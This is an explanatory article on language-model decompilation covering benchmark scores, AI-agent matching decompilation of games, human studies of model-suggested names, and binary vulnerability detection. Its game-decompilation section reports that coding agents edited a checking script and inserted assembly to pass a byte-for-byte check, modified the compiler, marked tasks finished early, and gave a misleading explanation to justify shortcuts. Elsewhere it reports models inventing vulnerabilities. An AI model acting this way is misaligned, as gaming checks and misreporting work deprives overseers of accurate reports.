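|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.5% | 74.8% | 90.7% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.9% | 65.3% | 96.2% | 63.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 93.7% | 57.0% | 86.0% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.4% | 13.7% | 71.6% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 81.3% | 13.7% | 77.5% | 44.1% |

Given disassembly, the two smallest models usually wrote valid C, but only about one function in seven behaved correctly. Given the high-level input, their code compiled less often but was correct two to three times as often. Plausible C may be easier to generate when the input places few constraints on it.

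Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off between compiling and correctness, but the larger models they tested don't really fit it. With the high-level input, Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on both measures and GPT-4.1 barely changed.

The strong results from disassembly seem to conflict with Kohli and colleagues' finding that pseudocode works best. Optimisation probably accounts for much of the difference, because Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues tested only unoptimised code (O0). Unoptimised assembly follows the source almost line by line, so a capable model can read it directly. In Kohli and colleagues' experiments at O0, Gemma 4 passed 34% of the tests when given assembly and 50% when given pseudocode. Most software that vendors ship is optimised, and at O2 the gap was wider, at 16% and 44%.

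Outputs usually passed all of a function's tests or none. Only 3% to 9% passed some and failed others, which makes partial test scores less informative than they might seem.

Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues also looked at which functions are hard to recover. The number of separate paths through a function turned out to be a poor guide. Halstead measures, which count the symbols in the code, worked better. One of them is difficulty:

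```
difficulty = (distinct operators / 2) × (uses of operands / distinct operands)
```

The central line of `total_cost`, `total += items[i].price * items[i].count`, has four distinct operators (`+=`, `[]`, `.` and `*`) and uses five distinct operands a total of seven times. Its difficulty is therefore 4/2 × 7/5 = 2.8. A related measure, effort, multiplies difficulty by the amount of code. GPT-4.1 succeeded on about 86% of the functions with the lowest effort scores and about 11% of those with the highest. Dense calculations on a few reused variables are therefore harder for a model than a long series of simple `if` statements.

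### Specialised models and newer general models

Most published comparisons use small or old general-purpose models, which makes specialised ones look better. Two 2026 papers include more recent models. *ASAP* gives Ghidra pseudocode to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement*, the AutoDecompiler paper, gives assembly to GPT-5.6. The figures are average re-executability over four optimisation levels.

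| System | Input | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Pseudocode | 85.7% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Pseudocode | 76.4% | 67.8% |
| ASAP, 9.3 billion parameters | Pseudocode and assembly | 75.2% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | Assembly | 60.1% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.6 in Codex, a coding agent | Assembly | 66.3% | 51.9% |
| CodeInverter, 6.7 billion parameters | Assembly | 62.1% | 54.4% |
| AutoDecompiler, 30 billion parameters | Assembly, up to three turns | 88.1% | 69.5% |

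With pseudocode as input, Claude Opus 4.8 beat ASAP without any training for the task, and GPT-5.5 roughly tied with it. From assembly, GPT-5.6 roughly tied with the much smaller CodeInverter. AutoDecompiler scored far higher than either, but it could revise its answer after compiler errors and failed tests. Adding Codex raised GPT-5.6's score on HumanEval but lowered it on MBPP, where the output at O3 compiled 54% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-5.6 alone.

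The input affects how much the new models' scores fall as compiler optimisation increases. On HumanEval, GPT-5.6 fell from 78.1% at O0 to 54.9% at O3 when working from assembly, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 90.9% to 84.7% when working from pseudocode. These are different models in different papers, so the input may not explain all of the gap, but the pattern matches the results for Gemma 4.

Specialised models still have practical advantages because they are cheap to run and let an analyst keep a confidential binary on a local machine. However, even the larger ones remain weaker on pseudocode from unfamiliar tools. On HumanEval, the 30-billion-parameter AutoDecompiler's lead over DeepSeek-V4 was about 27 points with IDA's pseudocode but 10 with Ghidra's.

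The general models' training data may include HumanEval and MBPP, which have been public since 2021. But Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models than those in the table, so the scores probably understate what the best current models can do on similar problems.

### From short functions to programs

High scores on HumanEval and MBPP do not carry over to larger software. The developers of ASAP also tested it on functions from BringUpBench, a collection of less trivial C programs that need few outside libraries:

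| System | HumanEval and MBPP | BringUpBench | BringUpBench, O3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | 71.9% | 34.4% | 28.6% |
| SK2Decompile | 64.7% | 27.0% | 19.7% |
| IDA | 23.9% | 21.7% | 18.3% |
| Ghidra | 24.9% | 4.8% | 2.7% |

Both models' scores fell by more than half, while IDA's pseudocode scored almost as high as before. SK2Decompile's lead over IDA so shrank from about 41 points to 5, and at O3 it nearly disappeared. ASAP's paper does not report results for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 on BringUpBench, so it is unclear how much of their advantage would remain.

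Even BringUpBench scores functions one at a time, as do the tests by Kohli, Gao and Pelayo-Benedet and their colleagues. Recovering a whole program is a much stricter goal, because small error rates add up, as they did for PCodeTrans on the coreutils programs. If errors were independent, a system would need to get 99.3% of functions right to have an even chance of recovering a 100-function program without a mistake. In real programs they are not, because one wrong struct definition can break every function that uses it.

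## Can AI agents rebuild the source of whole programs?

Hobbyists who rebuild old video games use matching decompilation to stop small errors from adding up. They accept a function only when it compiles to the same bytes as the original. They did this by hand for years, but in 2026 AI agents began doing much of the work on entire games.

### How matching decompilation works

The first step is to find the compiler and settings that the developers used. With any other compiler, even correct C will not match the original binary. Many Nintendo 64 games were compiled with IDO and many GameCube games with CodeWarrior, according to FanGamesDB's *How a game gets decompiled* (2026). GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes the search for the compiler behind *Klonoa: Empire of Dreams*, a 2001 Game Boy Advance game. Two popular compilers came out after the game, so the author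 tried agbcc, a version of GCC used for many other games on the console. The author stopped searching once simple functions matched.

The next step is to split the binary into functions. A disassembler found 93 in Klonoa, Ghidra found about 300 more, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, helped bring the total to 663. About a fifth are reachable only through pointers, such as those in tables of addresses, and not by direct calls. Some early boundaries were misplaced and cut functions in two, leaving fragments that no ordinary C function could reproduce.

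The work then repeats for each function:

1. Write a draft in C, often starting from a rule-based decompiler's output.
2. Compile it with the original compiler and settings.
3. Compare the result with the original, using a tool that shows which instructions differ.
4. Adjust the C and try again until nothing differs.
5. Put the C in place of the function's assembly and rebuild the game.

Step 4 can take many attempts because the C has to compile to the same bytes as the original. The loop in `total_cost` reads each item's price and then multiplies it by the count. If someone writes `items[i].count * items[i].price` instead, the compiler might read the count first. The total would be the same, but the bytes would differ and the function would fail the check.

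### What identical bytes prove

A function that compiles to the same instructions as the original behaves the same way on every input, including inputs that no test covers. The version of `total_cost` that adds instead of multiplying can't pass, because it compiles to different instructions. A matched function also keeps the original's bugs.

The comparison has to include references to other parts of the program. A compiler leaves the addresses of other functions and global variables blank, and the linker fills them in later. Two functions can therefore have identical bytes before linking but call different functions.

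A match does not recover names, comments or the way the developers divided their code into files, because none of these affect the instructions. It doesn't guarantee that every type is correct either. In the earlier example of the order with a 16-byte note, source that wrongly declares `note` as 20 bytes could still match.

People must therefore recover names separately. For Klonoa, Claude Code guessed function names from patterns in the assembly before anyone had decompiled the functions. It later played the game in a scriptable emulator, watched how values in memory changed, and used those changes to name fields in the game-state struct. While exploring, it found a minigame, unnoticed for 25 years, on the "Clear Save Data" screen.

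Matched code can be poor source code. C lets a programmer insert assembly, so an agent can copy in the original instructions and get a perfect match without recovering anything. It can also force the compiler to keep a variable in a particular register. When Claude Code got stuck on Klonoa, it relied heavily on such tricks and modified the compiler. The author at first accepted its explanation that ordinary C could not produce the original order of registers, until people with more decompilation experience rejected it. Chris Lewis, who leads two Nintendo 64 projects, says the C should match and also look like something a developer of that era would plausibly have written (quoted in Willison, 2025).

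### A test on 60 functions

GambiConf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* measured how often a language model succeeds at matching decompilation, using 30 functions from *Sonic Advance 3*, a Game Boy Advance game, and 30 from *Animal Forest*, a Nintendo 64 game. Volunteers had decompiled about a third of *Sonic Advance 3* and a quarter of *Animal Forest*. A scoring formula divided each game's functions into easy, medium and hard groups, and the author drew ten from each.

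The pipeline, called Mizuchi, first tries to match a function without a language model. A rule-based decompiler called m2c writes a draft, and a program called Permuter automatically changes it to find a better match. If this fails, the pipeline uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompt contains m2c's draft, the relevant type definitions, the declarations of related functions and up to five similar functions that people have already decompiled. After each failed attempt, the model receives the compiler's errors or a report of the differences. It gets 12 attempts. It can't edit the project's files or build scripts, which prevents some of the cheating seen with Klonoa.

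The author ran the test three times on each game. On average, the pipeline matched 74% of the functions, and the best run matched 80%. Of the 60 functions, 41 matched every time, 12 never matched and 7 matched only in some runs. The model was responsible for most of the matches, although m2c alone matched 4 of the 30 *Animal Forest* functions in each run. m2c matched none from *Sonic Advance 3*, probably because its support for that console's processor was only months old.

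Nearly half of the model's successes came on the first attempt. After three failed attempts, the chance of an eventual match fell to about one in four. Longer searches sometimes succeed, and Lewis once saw Claude match a function after 87 attempts. Some failures had more to do with slow service than with decompilation. During part of the test, Anthropic's service slowed from 57 tokens per second to 11, and the model often ran out of time and submitted code that did not compile.

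The 74% applies to functions that suited the tools. The author left out *Sonic Advance 3* functions in an instruction format that m2c and the compiler handled badly, and *Animal Forest* functions for which a script could not collect the necessary definitions. But Sonnet 4.6 is well behind the best models of late 2026. Lewis's *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* describes a small experiment in which Opus, a stronger model, matched five of seven functions that Sonnet 4.5 had failed to match.

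### Whole games

Lewis and other volunteers finished decompiling the original *Snowboard Kids*, a Nintendo 64 racing game, in August 2026. Every function now has C code that compiles to the original machine code. The project took 84 days, compared with 596 for the sequel, which they had decompiled first. In *Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days* (2026), Lewis attributes only part of the difference to AI, because he also had nearly two years of experience with a similar game. Experts had to step in for about 4.8% of the commits that added matching code, and Lewis writes that no amount of AI could have replaced the main contributors.

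Matching C covers 51% of Klonoa's code by size. The rest will probably go more slowly because it contains more of the hardest functions. The share of functions matched can be higher than the share of code matched, because short functions are usually easier to match.

The largest of these projects is a reconstruction of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, a 2009 shooter. The developer Maurice Heumann and several collaborators wanted an accurate, readable version in C++. As Heumann (2026) explains in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, they began with four agents. Three decompiled functions using IDA, and the fourth reviewed their work. The agents tended to lose focus or mark tasks as finished too early, so a script prompted them every hour to reread their instructions.

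After a month, the agents had decompiled about 80% of the game. It started, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was easy to read, but much of it was wrong. The agents had used incorrect function signatures, types and struct layouts, invented some logic and removed other logic. In one case, they replaced simple reads of global variables with table lookups that took orders of magnitude longer.

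The reviewing agent missed these problems partly because nobody had defined what counted as correct. The team also wanted to modernise the game, so a difference from the original was not necessarily a mistake. When an agent left a comment justifying a change, the reviewer tended to accept it without checking the binary.

Heumann's team then postponed the modernisation and added a byte-for-byte check. According to CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Code Verification* (2026), the team compiled each function with the original tools and confirmed that its references pointed to the right places. The agents tried to get around the check by inserting assembly and by editing the checking script to skip their functions. The team then ran the check on a separate system and verified that the script was unchanged.

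By October 2026, the reconstruction contained 99% of the game's functions, and 83% matched the original exactly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild*. The game was fully playable. Heumann estimates that the three-month project used 600 to 700 billion tokens. He puts the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions, or at least $200,000 without them, presumably at per-token prices. Activision, the game's publisher, has since had material from the project taken down, according to PlayGround.ru's *Activision удалила материалы ИИ-декомпиляции Call of Duty*.

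### Matched functions and working programs

A working program is weak evidence that its source is accurate, as the first month of the Modern Warfare 2 project showed. Starting the game and loading a map uses only some of its functions, and many errors in those have no visible effect. The byte check now confirms the behaviour of 83% of the functions. The agents have also rewritten another 16%, for which the main evidence is that the game plays properly. Some of these may behave correctly and differ from the original only in details such as register use, but others may contain errors like those from the first month.

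Most projects that decompile console games start by splitting the game into assembly files that build back into an identical copy. Each matched function then replaces one piece of assembly, so the game works just as well with 5% of its code matched as with 95%. The percentage measures only how much of the game people can read and change as C.

Static recompilation also produces a working program without recovering its source, by translating a game's machine code directly into a form that runs on a modern PC. ProgramBench, a benchmark that Meta released in May 2026, doesn't let the agent read the binary. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the agent can only run the program and read its documentation, and has to write a replacement that passes hidden tests. A replacement could pass every test without sharing any code with the original.

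### The closure of decomp.dev

Hobbyists came into conflict over the difference between running a game and understanding it. On October 15, 2026, Luke Street, known as "encounter", announced the closure of decomp.dev, a website that tracked how much of each game volunteers had matched. *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that the site has removed its public index and stopped accepting new projects, but still hosts the pages of existing ones.

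In the statement quoted by Koebler (2026) in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, Street wrote that recent models could speed up the work significantly with guidance and careful review. He objected to how people used them. Some copied unfinished projects and had AI complete them, contributing little to the originals. Others rushed out barely working PC versions while volunteers were still decompiling the game.

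VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) gives more of the statement. Street objected to "drive-by contributions" from people who had not tried to check that their code was good. He also argued that decompilation was mainly research into how games work, and that many people now used the word for any quick PC version. The site's progress bars had once encouraged volunteers, but he felt they had become a "hollow numbers game" for people with tokens to spend. He ran the site alone and could not set and enforce standards for hundreds of projects.

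### Why other software is harder

TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes the sudden progress on games largely to the automatic check, which lets agents work for hours without a person grading the results. The check depends on having the right compiler. Hobbyists have already identified the few compilers used for the popular consoles. Modern Warfare 2 shows that the approach can also work for a commercial PC program if the original tools are available. For other commercial software, an analyst may have to search through many combinations of compiler version and settings. Firmware makers often use specialised compilers that are hard to obtain, and malware authors can scramble their code after compiling it.

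Agents can also divide a game among themselves because most functions in these projects can be compiled and checked separately. But modern compilers can optimise a whole program at once, inlining functions from one file into another. One function's bytes may then depend on the source of several others, so an agent can't match that function separately. Malware authors can also break up functions to make analysis harder.

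Game decompilation also benefits from a lot of earlier human work. TechSpot notes that many of the projects finished in 2026 built on five or six years of volunteer effort. In the 60-function test, the model could consult similar functions that people had already matched, and Street says newer models are good at finding names in related symbols and debug information. There may be no public material of this kind for proprietary firmware or new malware.

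Without the original compiler, agents have to check the rebuilt source with tests or by comparing the two programs as they run, which leaves the gaps in coverage described earlier. They can still learn a great deal from the binary. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of the challenges in SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering benchmark, on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. The benchmark's binaries come from private programs, so the models are unlikely to have memorized their source.

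## Does model-recovered code help human analysts?

Recovered names and cleaner code help an analyst if they speed up understanding or reduce mistakes. Similarity scores and tests can't measure this because they don't involve a reader. A few researchers have run controlled experiments on people. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed one.

### The survey and the experiment

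Basque and colleagues first surveyed 153 people who had used language models for reverse engineering. About two-thirds found the models helpful some of the time, and roughly another quarter found them clearly helpful. The most common use, reported by 64%, was summarising functions. Smaller groups used models to identify known algorithms, rename functions and variables, or look for vulnerabilities.

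The researchers built these features into a plugin for IDA, along with a chat window. They then asked 24 self-described experts, who averaged six years of experience, and 24 self-described novices, who averaged two, to analyse two small programs. Each participant had the plugin for one program, chosen at random, and worked without it on the other. The plugin offered five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with GPT-4o as the default.

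Each program had 26 functions and protected a secret file. Participants had to explain in writing how an attacker could read it:

- **RPC** is a server that encodes, compresses and encrypts its messages. The attacker has to find the administrator's name in the code, guess a key that depends on the time, and send the right sequence of commands.
- **Secrets** stores encrypted files. A flaw in its command for viewing files exposes a hash of the administrator's key. The key depends on only two bytes, so the attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities.

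Two researchers marked each explanation out of eight. Seven points were for specific discoveries, such as the name of an encryption algorithm, and one was for a complete solution. The main measure was the understanding rate:

```
understanding rate = points scored / minutes spent
```

### Novices sped up, but experts did not

Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without a model and 0.07 with one, an improvement of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded rates (p = 0.03). The effect size was 0.38, described in the paper as medium. If this is Cliff's delta, one of the paper's two measures of effect size, a randomly chosen novice with a model would have a higher rate than one without about 69% of the time.

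With a model, the novices' rate was not significantly different from the experts'. This doesn't show that the two groups were equal, because an experiment with 24 people per group could easily miss a moderate difference.

The improvement is in points scored per minute, so it also doesn't mean that novices understood twice as much. Someone who scores 3 points in 30 minutes has a rate of 0.10, while someone who scores 6 points in 75 minutes has a lower rate, 0.08, despite understanding more.

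Experts' average rate rose only slightly with a model, and the change was not significant, perhaps because the model's effect varied by function. Experts with a model were faster on four functions that implement standard algorithms, such as Base64 decoding and TEA encryption. The speed-up is given as up to 2.4 times in the abstract, but as "at least 248% faster" elsewhere in the paper. On two functions with custom logic, experts with a model were at least 314% slower. Basque and colleagues think experts put the time they saved on standard code into the custom code, but the model's answers may also have confused them.

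Participants' own impressions were more positive than these results. Of the 48, 44 agreed that the model helped them understand functions faster.

### More names without more understanding

The plugin greatly increased the number of names, types and comments that participants added to the pseudocode:

| | Without a model | With a model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 54 | 84 | 56% |
| Novices | 41 | 67 | 63% |

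Both increases were statistically significant (p = 0.01, with effect sizes of 0.52 for experts and 0.43 for novices). The abstract reports an increase of at least 66%, slightly more than these averages imply.

Participants who added more names, types and comments by hand tended to score higher (p = 0.01). The number the model added did not correlate significantly with the score (p = 0.34). Basque and colleagues suggest that naming a function helps because it forces an analyst to decide what the function does. The reverse is also plausible, since people find it easier to name a function they already understand.

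Model summaries seemed most useful when participants read them and then renamed the functions themselves. Participants who did this more often had higher understanding rates (p = 0.01, effect size 0.40).

The quality of the model's names depended on the kind of function. For 13 functions that implement known algorithms, 85% of the model's names had the right meaning, compared with 66% of people's names. (The paper calls this difference significant but prints p = 0.4, probably a misprint for 0.04.) For 37 other functions, 57% of the model's names and 65% of people's names were right, but the difference was not significant.

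Basque and colleagues also compared the ten model users with the highest understanding rates to the ten with the lowest. The two groups sent a similar number of queries overall, but the top ten averaged 1.7 per function and the bottom ten 3.4. Nine of the top ten usually asked all their questions about a function on their first visit to it. This doesn't prove that asking early works better, because nine of the bottom ten were novices, compared with five of the top ten, and people who are stuck tend to come back and ask again.

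### Invented vulnerabilities

Three participants wrongly reported that RPC contained a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. The model had suggested the overflow, in a different function each time, after they asked it to look for vulnerabilities. They spent at least 231% more time than average on those functions.

The paper says invented vulnerabilities harmed some experts, but it doesn't say whether these three participants were experts or novices. One expert separately complained that the model had reported a nonexistent use-after-free, a bug in which a program uses memory it has already released.

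Participants who used the vulnerability feature more often tended to score lower (p = 0.01, effect size −0.35). But only 34 of the 1,517 interactions with the models used this feature, and some participants may have tried it because they were already struggling.

Of the 96 written explanations, 20 contained at least one misunderstanding, 10 from participants with a model and 10 from those without. EURECOM, the French research institute where one of the authors works, says in its summary of the study that model suggestions caused false leads in about 20% of sessions, which doesn't match that even split. The type of error did differ between the groups. Only model users described something that did not exist, and all three cases were the invented overflows.

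### What the experiment can show

Random assignment determined who had the plugin for which program, so the novices' result is fairly good evidence that the plugin helped them with these two programs. It doesn't show which feature helped, because participants had summaries, names and chat at the same time.

Participants could only read the code, not run it. With a debugger, they might have disproved the invented overflows quickly. Each program also had fewer than 500 lines and no deliberate obfuscation, while real binaries can have thousands of functions. According to the main text, 39 of the 48 participants considered the programs representative of real software, but the responses in the appendix add up to only 31.

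The models are also old. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave the same programs to nine newer models, which worked alone in IDA. The table compares four of them with the ten people who had the highest understanding rates on each program. Scores are out of seven.

| | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
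| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The three strongest models took about 11 minutes per program, while the top ten people took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets. The programs and their source code were already public, so the models may have seen them in training.

These three models never used the tools for renaming variables and functions. When Doria and colleagues gave them the original source instead of pseudocode, the models opened fewer functions but scored about the same. So on programs this small, even perfect names and types would have added little to their scores. The experiment did not pair the new models with people, so it can't show whether they would help experts more than GPT-4o did.

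### Testing names and types alone

Yang, Grandel and colleagues tested recovered names and types, without summaries or chat, in *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (2025). They showed 40 people, mostly students, four short functions from open-source projects and asked two questions about each. For each function, they randomly assigned each participant either ordinary Hex-Rays pseudocode or the same code with names and types from DIRTY.

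DIRTY's suggestions made no statistically significant difference to how many questions people answered correctly or how long they took. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The estimated odds of a correct answer with DIRTY were 0.93 times the odds without it, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.60 to 1.45, calculated from the standard error.

One function, `postorder`, shows how a suggestion can mislead. It visits every node of a tree and calls another function on each one. Participants had to match its three arguments to their purposes:

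| Purpose | Hex-Rays | DIRTY |
|---|---|---|
| The tree | `a1`, a pointer | `t`, a tree |
| The function to call | `a2`, a function pointer | `e`, a generic pointer |
| Extra data for that function | `a3`, an integer | `cmp`, a comparison function |

DIRTY correctly predicted that one argument was a function, but labeled the wrong one. Nearly half of the people who saw its version answered incorrectly, while almost everyone who saw the Hex-Rays version answered correctly (p = 0.01). The mistake was visible in the code, which calls `e` and passes `cmp` to it. People who answered correctly said they had checked how the code used the arguments. Those who answered incorrectly had mostly relied on the names and types.

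Misleading names can also slow down people who reach the right answer. On a question about another function, people who saw DIRTY's version took about three and a half minutes longer to answer correctly. Yang and colleagues suspect that one reason was a variable DIRTY had named `ret`, although the function never returned it. DIRTY had also chosen a struct with the wrong layout, so an array access seemed to involve a field called `size`.

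Participants strongly preferred DIRTY's names to the placeholders anyway. Across all four functions, those who answered incorrectly tended to rate DIRTY's types as more helpful than those who answered correctly did (p = 0.02). On one function, people did better with DIRTY's types but often said the types had hindered them.

This makes opinion surveys weak evidence that a tool works, although several developers rely on them. *FidelityGPT* (2025) asked 15 people to rate repaired code, and *BinXSight* (2026) asked 27 whether its summaries of binaries were helpful. In *ALT4Decompile* (2025), 12 people voted on which decompiled code had the best names and comments, and the least experienced benefited most. That result fits the pattern in the Basque study, but the vote didn't measure whether participants understood the code.

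Suggestions closer to the original names were not reliably more helpful either. Yang and colleagues found that people took longer on functions where DIRTY's suggestions were closer to the original by most measures, including BLEU and CodeBLEU. But the study used only four functions, and the harder ones may have happened to get the better names.

*REx86* (2025) tested whether comments on assembly helped 43 students work out, within three hours, what a piece of malware was for. The malware was a small program made for the experiment that planted evidence to incriminate the computer's user. The success rate was 53% for students with comments and chat from a model trained for the task, 31% for those with the same model without the extra training, and 33% for those with no model. The groups were too small for these differences to be statistically significant, but students with the specially trained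 model rated it higher for helping them understand individual lines (p = 0.03).

### Deciding which names to check

Names that people choose can mislead readers too. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) describes an experiment in which Avidan and Feitelson showed readers six real functions, each with either its original variable names or letters such as `a`, `b` and `c`. Some of the original names were so misleading that readers did better with the letters.

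A placeholder like `uVar1` has a similar advantage over a wrong name, as in the earlier example where the name `size` hid a bug in `total_cost`. A wrong function name can lead an analyst to skip the whole function. If a model gives the name `validate_order` to a function that only logs orders, an analyst might assume it rejects orders too long for a buffer and never read its code.

Checking every name would cancel out much of the time saved, so it makes sense to start with the names that a conclusion depends on. If an analyst decides a memory copy is safe because of a variable called `max_len`, they should check where its value comes from and whether it counts bytes or items. A wrong name in code unrelated to the copy matters much less.

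Some names are also easier to check than others. An analyst can test a function called `base64_decode` on a known input, or compare its constants with the published algorithm. In `postorder`, a single line showed that the labels were wrong. The name of a struct field can take much longer to verify, because the evidence may be spread across many functions.

Tools could keep the decompiler's placeholder next to the model's suggested name, for example `uVar1_length`, so that analysts get the hint but can still see that it is a guess. They could then remove the placeholder once they had checked the name against the code.

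## Can models find vulnerabilities without the source code?

To find a vulnerability, a model may have to notice a single missing check or a size that is slightly too large. A stripped binary keeps only some of the evidence of such mistakes, so some vulnerabilities should be much easier to find than others.

### Which clues survive compilation

Take the shop's order from earlier, a struct with a 16-byte `note` followed by a four-byte `total`. Suppose this function stores the customer's note:

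```c
/* The caller must check that len fits in note. */
void set_note(struct order *o, const char *text, unsigned len) {
    memcpy(o->note, text, len);
}
```

For a stripped build, Ghidra would print something like this:

```c
void FUN_00101200(void *param_1, void *param_2, uint param_3)
{
  memcpy(param_1, param_2, (ulong)param_3);
}
```

A reader can still see that the function copies memory using a length the caller chooses and doesn't check that length. But the 16-byte limit and the comment making the caller responsible for the check are gone. If another function creates the order with `malloc(20)`, the 20 survives, but it is the size of the whole order, so a reader can't tell from it that a 20-byte note is too long.

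| Clue | In a stripped binary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operations and their order | Kept | The program frees memory and then uses it |
| Sizes the program uses as it runs | Kept | `malloc(20)` |
| Calls to shared libraries | Kept, with names | `memcpy` |
| Checks | Kept, but limits become bare numbers | A comparison with 16 |
| Declared bounds | Mostly lost | `note[16]` inside a larger struct |
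| Intent | Mostly lost | Comments and names |

Most of the evidence of memory errors is in the first four rows, while finding logic errors depends more on the last row. If the shop's program applies a discount twice, the binary contains both multiplications, but it doesn't record that the shop meant to allow only one discount.

The binary can also contain a vulnerability that the source doesn't show. Manuel, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reverse Engineering*, point out that some vulnerabilities depend on the hardware, the operating system or what the compiler did. For example, a C compiler may delete an overflow check if the language rules let it assume the overflow never happens.

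### Early detectors

Manuel and colleagues gave several language models 200 pairs of vulnerable and safe samples, both as source code and as Ghidra's pseudocode. The models had to classify the type of vulnerability. GPT-4's F1 score fell from 0.75 on the source code to 0.67 on the pseudocode, and Gemini's fell from 0.68 to 0.54.

DeBinVul is a dataset of 150,872 samples for training models on decompiled code, built to narrow this gap. It contains real functions that have reported vulnerabilities, programs written to test security tools, and real code with bugs inserted by a language model. Training on it raised Llama 3's F1 score for deciding whether a function was vulnerable from 0.69 to 0.93.

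That score depends heavily on the mix of functions in the test. The published accuracy figures imply that roughly 60% were vulnerable, far more than in real software. The trained Llama 3 caught 93% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 13% of the safe ones. If 600 of 1,000 functions were vulnerable, those rates would give 558 correct warnings and 52 false alarms. If only 30 were vulnerable, there would be 28 correct warnings and about 126 false alarms.

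Hussain, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VulBinLLM*, tried to make bugs more prominent in decompiled code. Their system uses GPT-4o first to rename variables and add comments about possible weaknesses, then to look for vulnerabilities in the annotated code. The system uses a queue of functions and a database of earlier findings to work through binaries too long for a single prompt.

Hussain and colleagues tested VulBinLLM on stripped binaries from Juliet, a collection of small artificial programs with known flaws. It found every flaw in the four categories they report. For integer overflows, its accuracy was 99.3%, compared with 62.1% for an earlier system called LATTE. The comparison is inexact because LATTE's results are counted by test case and VulBinLLM's by file. Results on artificial programs are also a weak guide to performance on real ones. A mistaken comment from the method's first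 step could lead the model in the second step to label a harmless function as vulnerable.

In a preliminary check, Hussain and colleagues asked five models about two decompiled programs without this extra help. Four spotted a loop that ran past the end of a matrix, but none noticed that the other program passed untrusted text to the operating system as a command. This may be because the loop's mistake is visible in its arithmetic, while recognizing the second flaw requires knowing where the text comes from and whether the programmer meant to trust it.

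### VulDec: decompile, then classify

In *VulDec*, Grasso, Liguori and colleagues (2026) used real software and a more realistic share of vulnerable functions. They took labelled functions from 24 open-source projects, including Linux and OpenSSL, and matched them with the machine code in Debian's packages. This gave more than 59,000 pairs of C and assembly for x86 and Arm processors.

VulDec first translates a function's assembly into C with a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, then labels the C as vulnerable or safe with PLBART, a much smaller model. PLBART was trained on original source code, not decompiled code. Both models handle only short functions. After Grasso and colleagues removed the longer ones, about 3% of the functions left for testing the classifier were vulnerable.

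The main result is a macro F1 score of 0.61. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for each label:

```
macro F1 = (F1 for vulnerable functions + F1 for safe functions) / 2
         = (0.26 + 0.96) / 2
         = 0.61
```

The high F1 for safe functions raises the macro F1 despite the low F1 for vulnerable functions. A program that labelled every function safe would find no vulnerabilities but still have a macro F1 of 0.49, the average of 0.98 for safe functions and 0 for vulnerable ones.

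The 0.61 was also measured on original source code, from projects the classifier had seen in training. When Grasso and colleagues ran the full system, from assembly to label, on more than a thousand functions from three other projects, macro F1 fell to 0.57. The table shows what both results would mean for an analyst examining a program with 1,000 functions, 30 of them vulnerable.

| Test | Functions flagged | Really vulnerable | False alarms | Vulnerabilities missed |
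|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code, familiar projects | 74 | 13 | 61 | 17 |
| Decompiled code, new projects | 60 | 8 | 52 | 22 |

In the second case, an analyst would read about seven functions for each real vulnerability found and still miss nearly three-quarters of the vulnerabilities. That is four to five times better than picking functions at random. Grasso and colleagues recommend the tool only as a first pass to help people decide where to look.

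Decompilation does not seem to have caused the drop. The classifier did almost exactly as well on the original source of the functions from the new projects as on the decompiled versions. It also did no better on functions whose decompiled code looked more like the source. Grasso and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on the style of the projects it was trained on. A better decompiler would therefore do little to help this classifier.

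A small model trained to classify x86 assembly directly, without decompilation, labelled everything safe. PLBART found only 4% of the vulnerable functions when given Ghidra's pseudocode. That comparison puts Ghidra at a disadvantage because it received each function without the rest of the binary, and PLBART at a disadvantage because it had not been trained on Ghidra's style of code.

A classifier that reads one function at a time can lack the information it needs, even with the source. `set_note` is safe only if every caller checks the length, and those checks don't appear in the source or pseudocode of `set_note`. Agents can look for them because they can open the callers and run the program.

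### SLYP: agents on Windows services

In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) present SLYP, an agent for commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) software. They tested it mainly on Windows services that use the Component Object Model (COM), which lets one program call functions in another. Some of these services have more privileges than the programs that call them, so a memory error in such a service can give an attacker those extra privileges.

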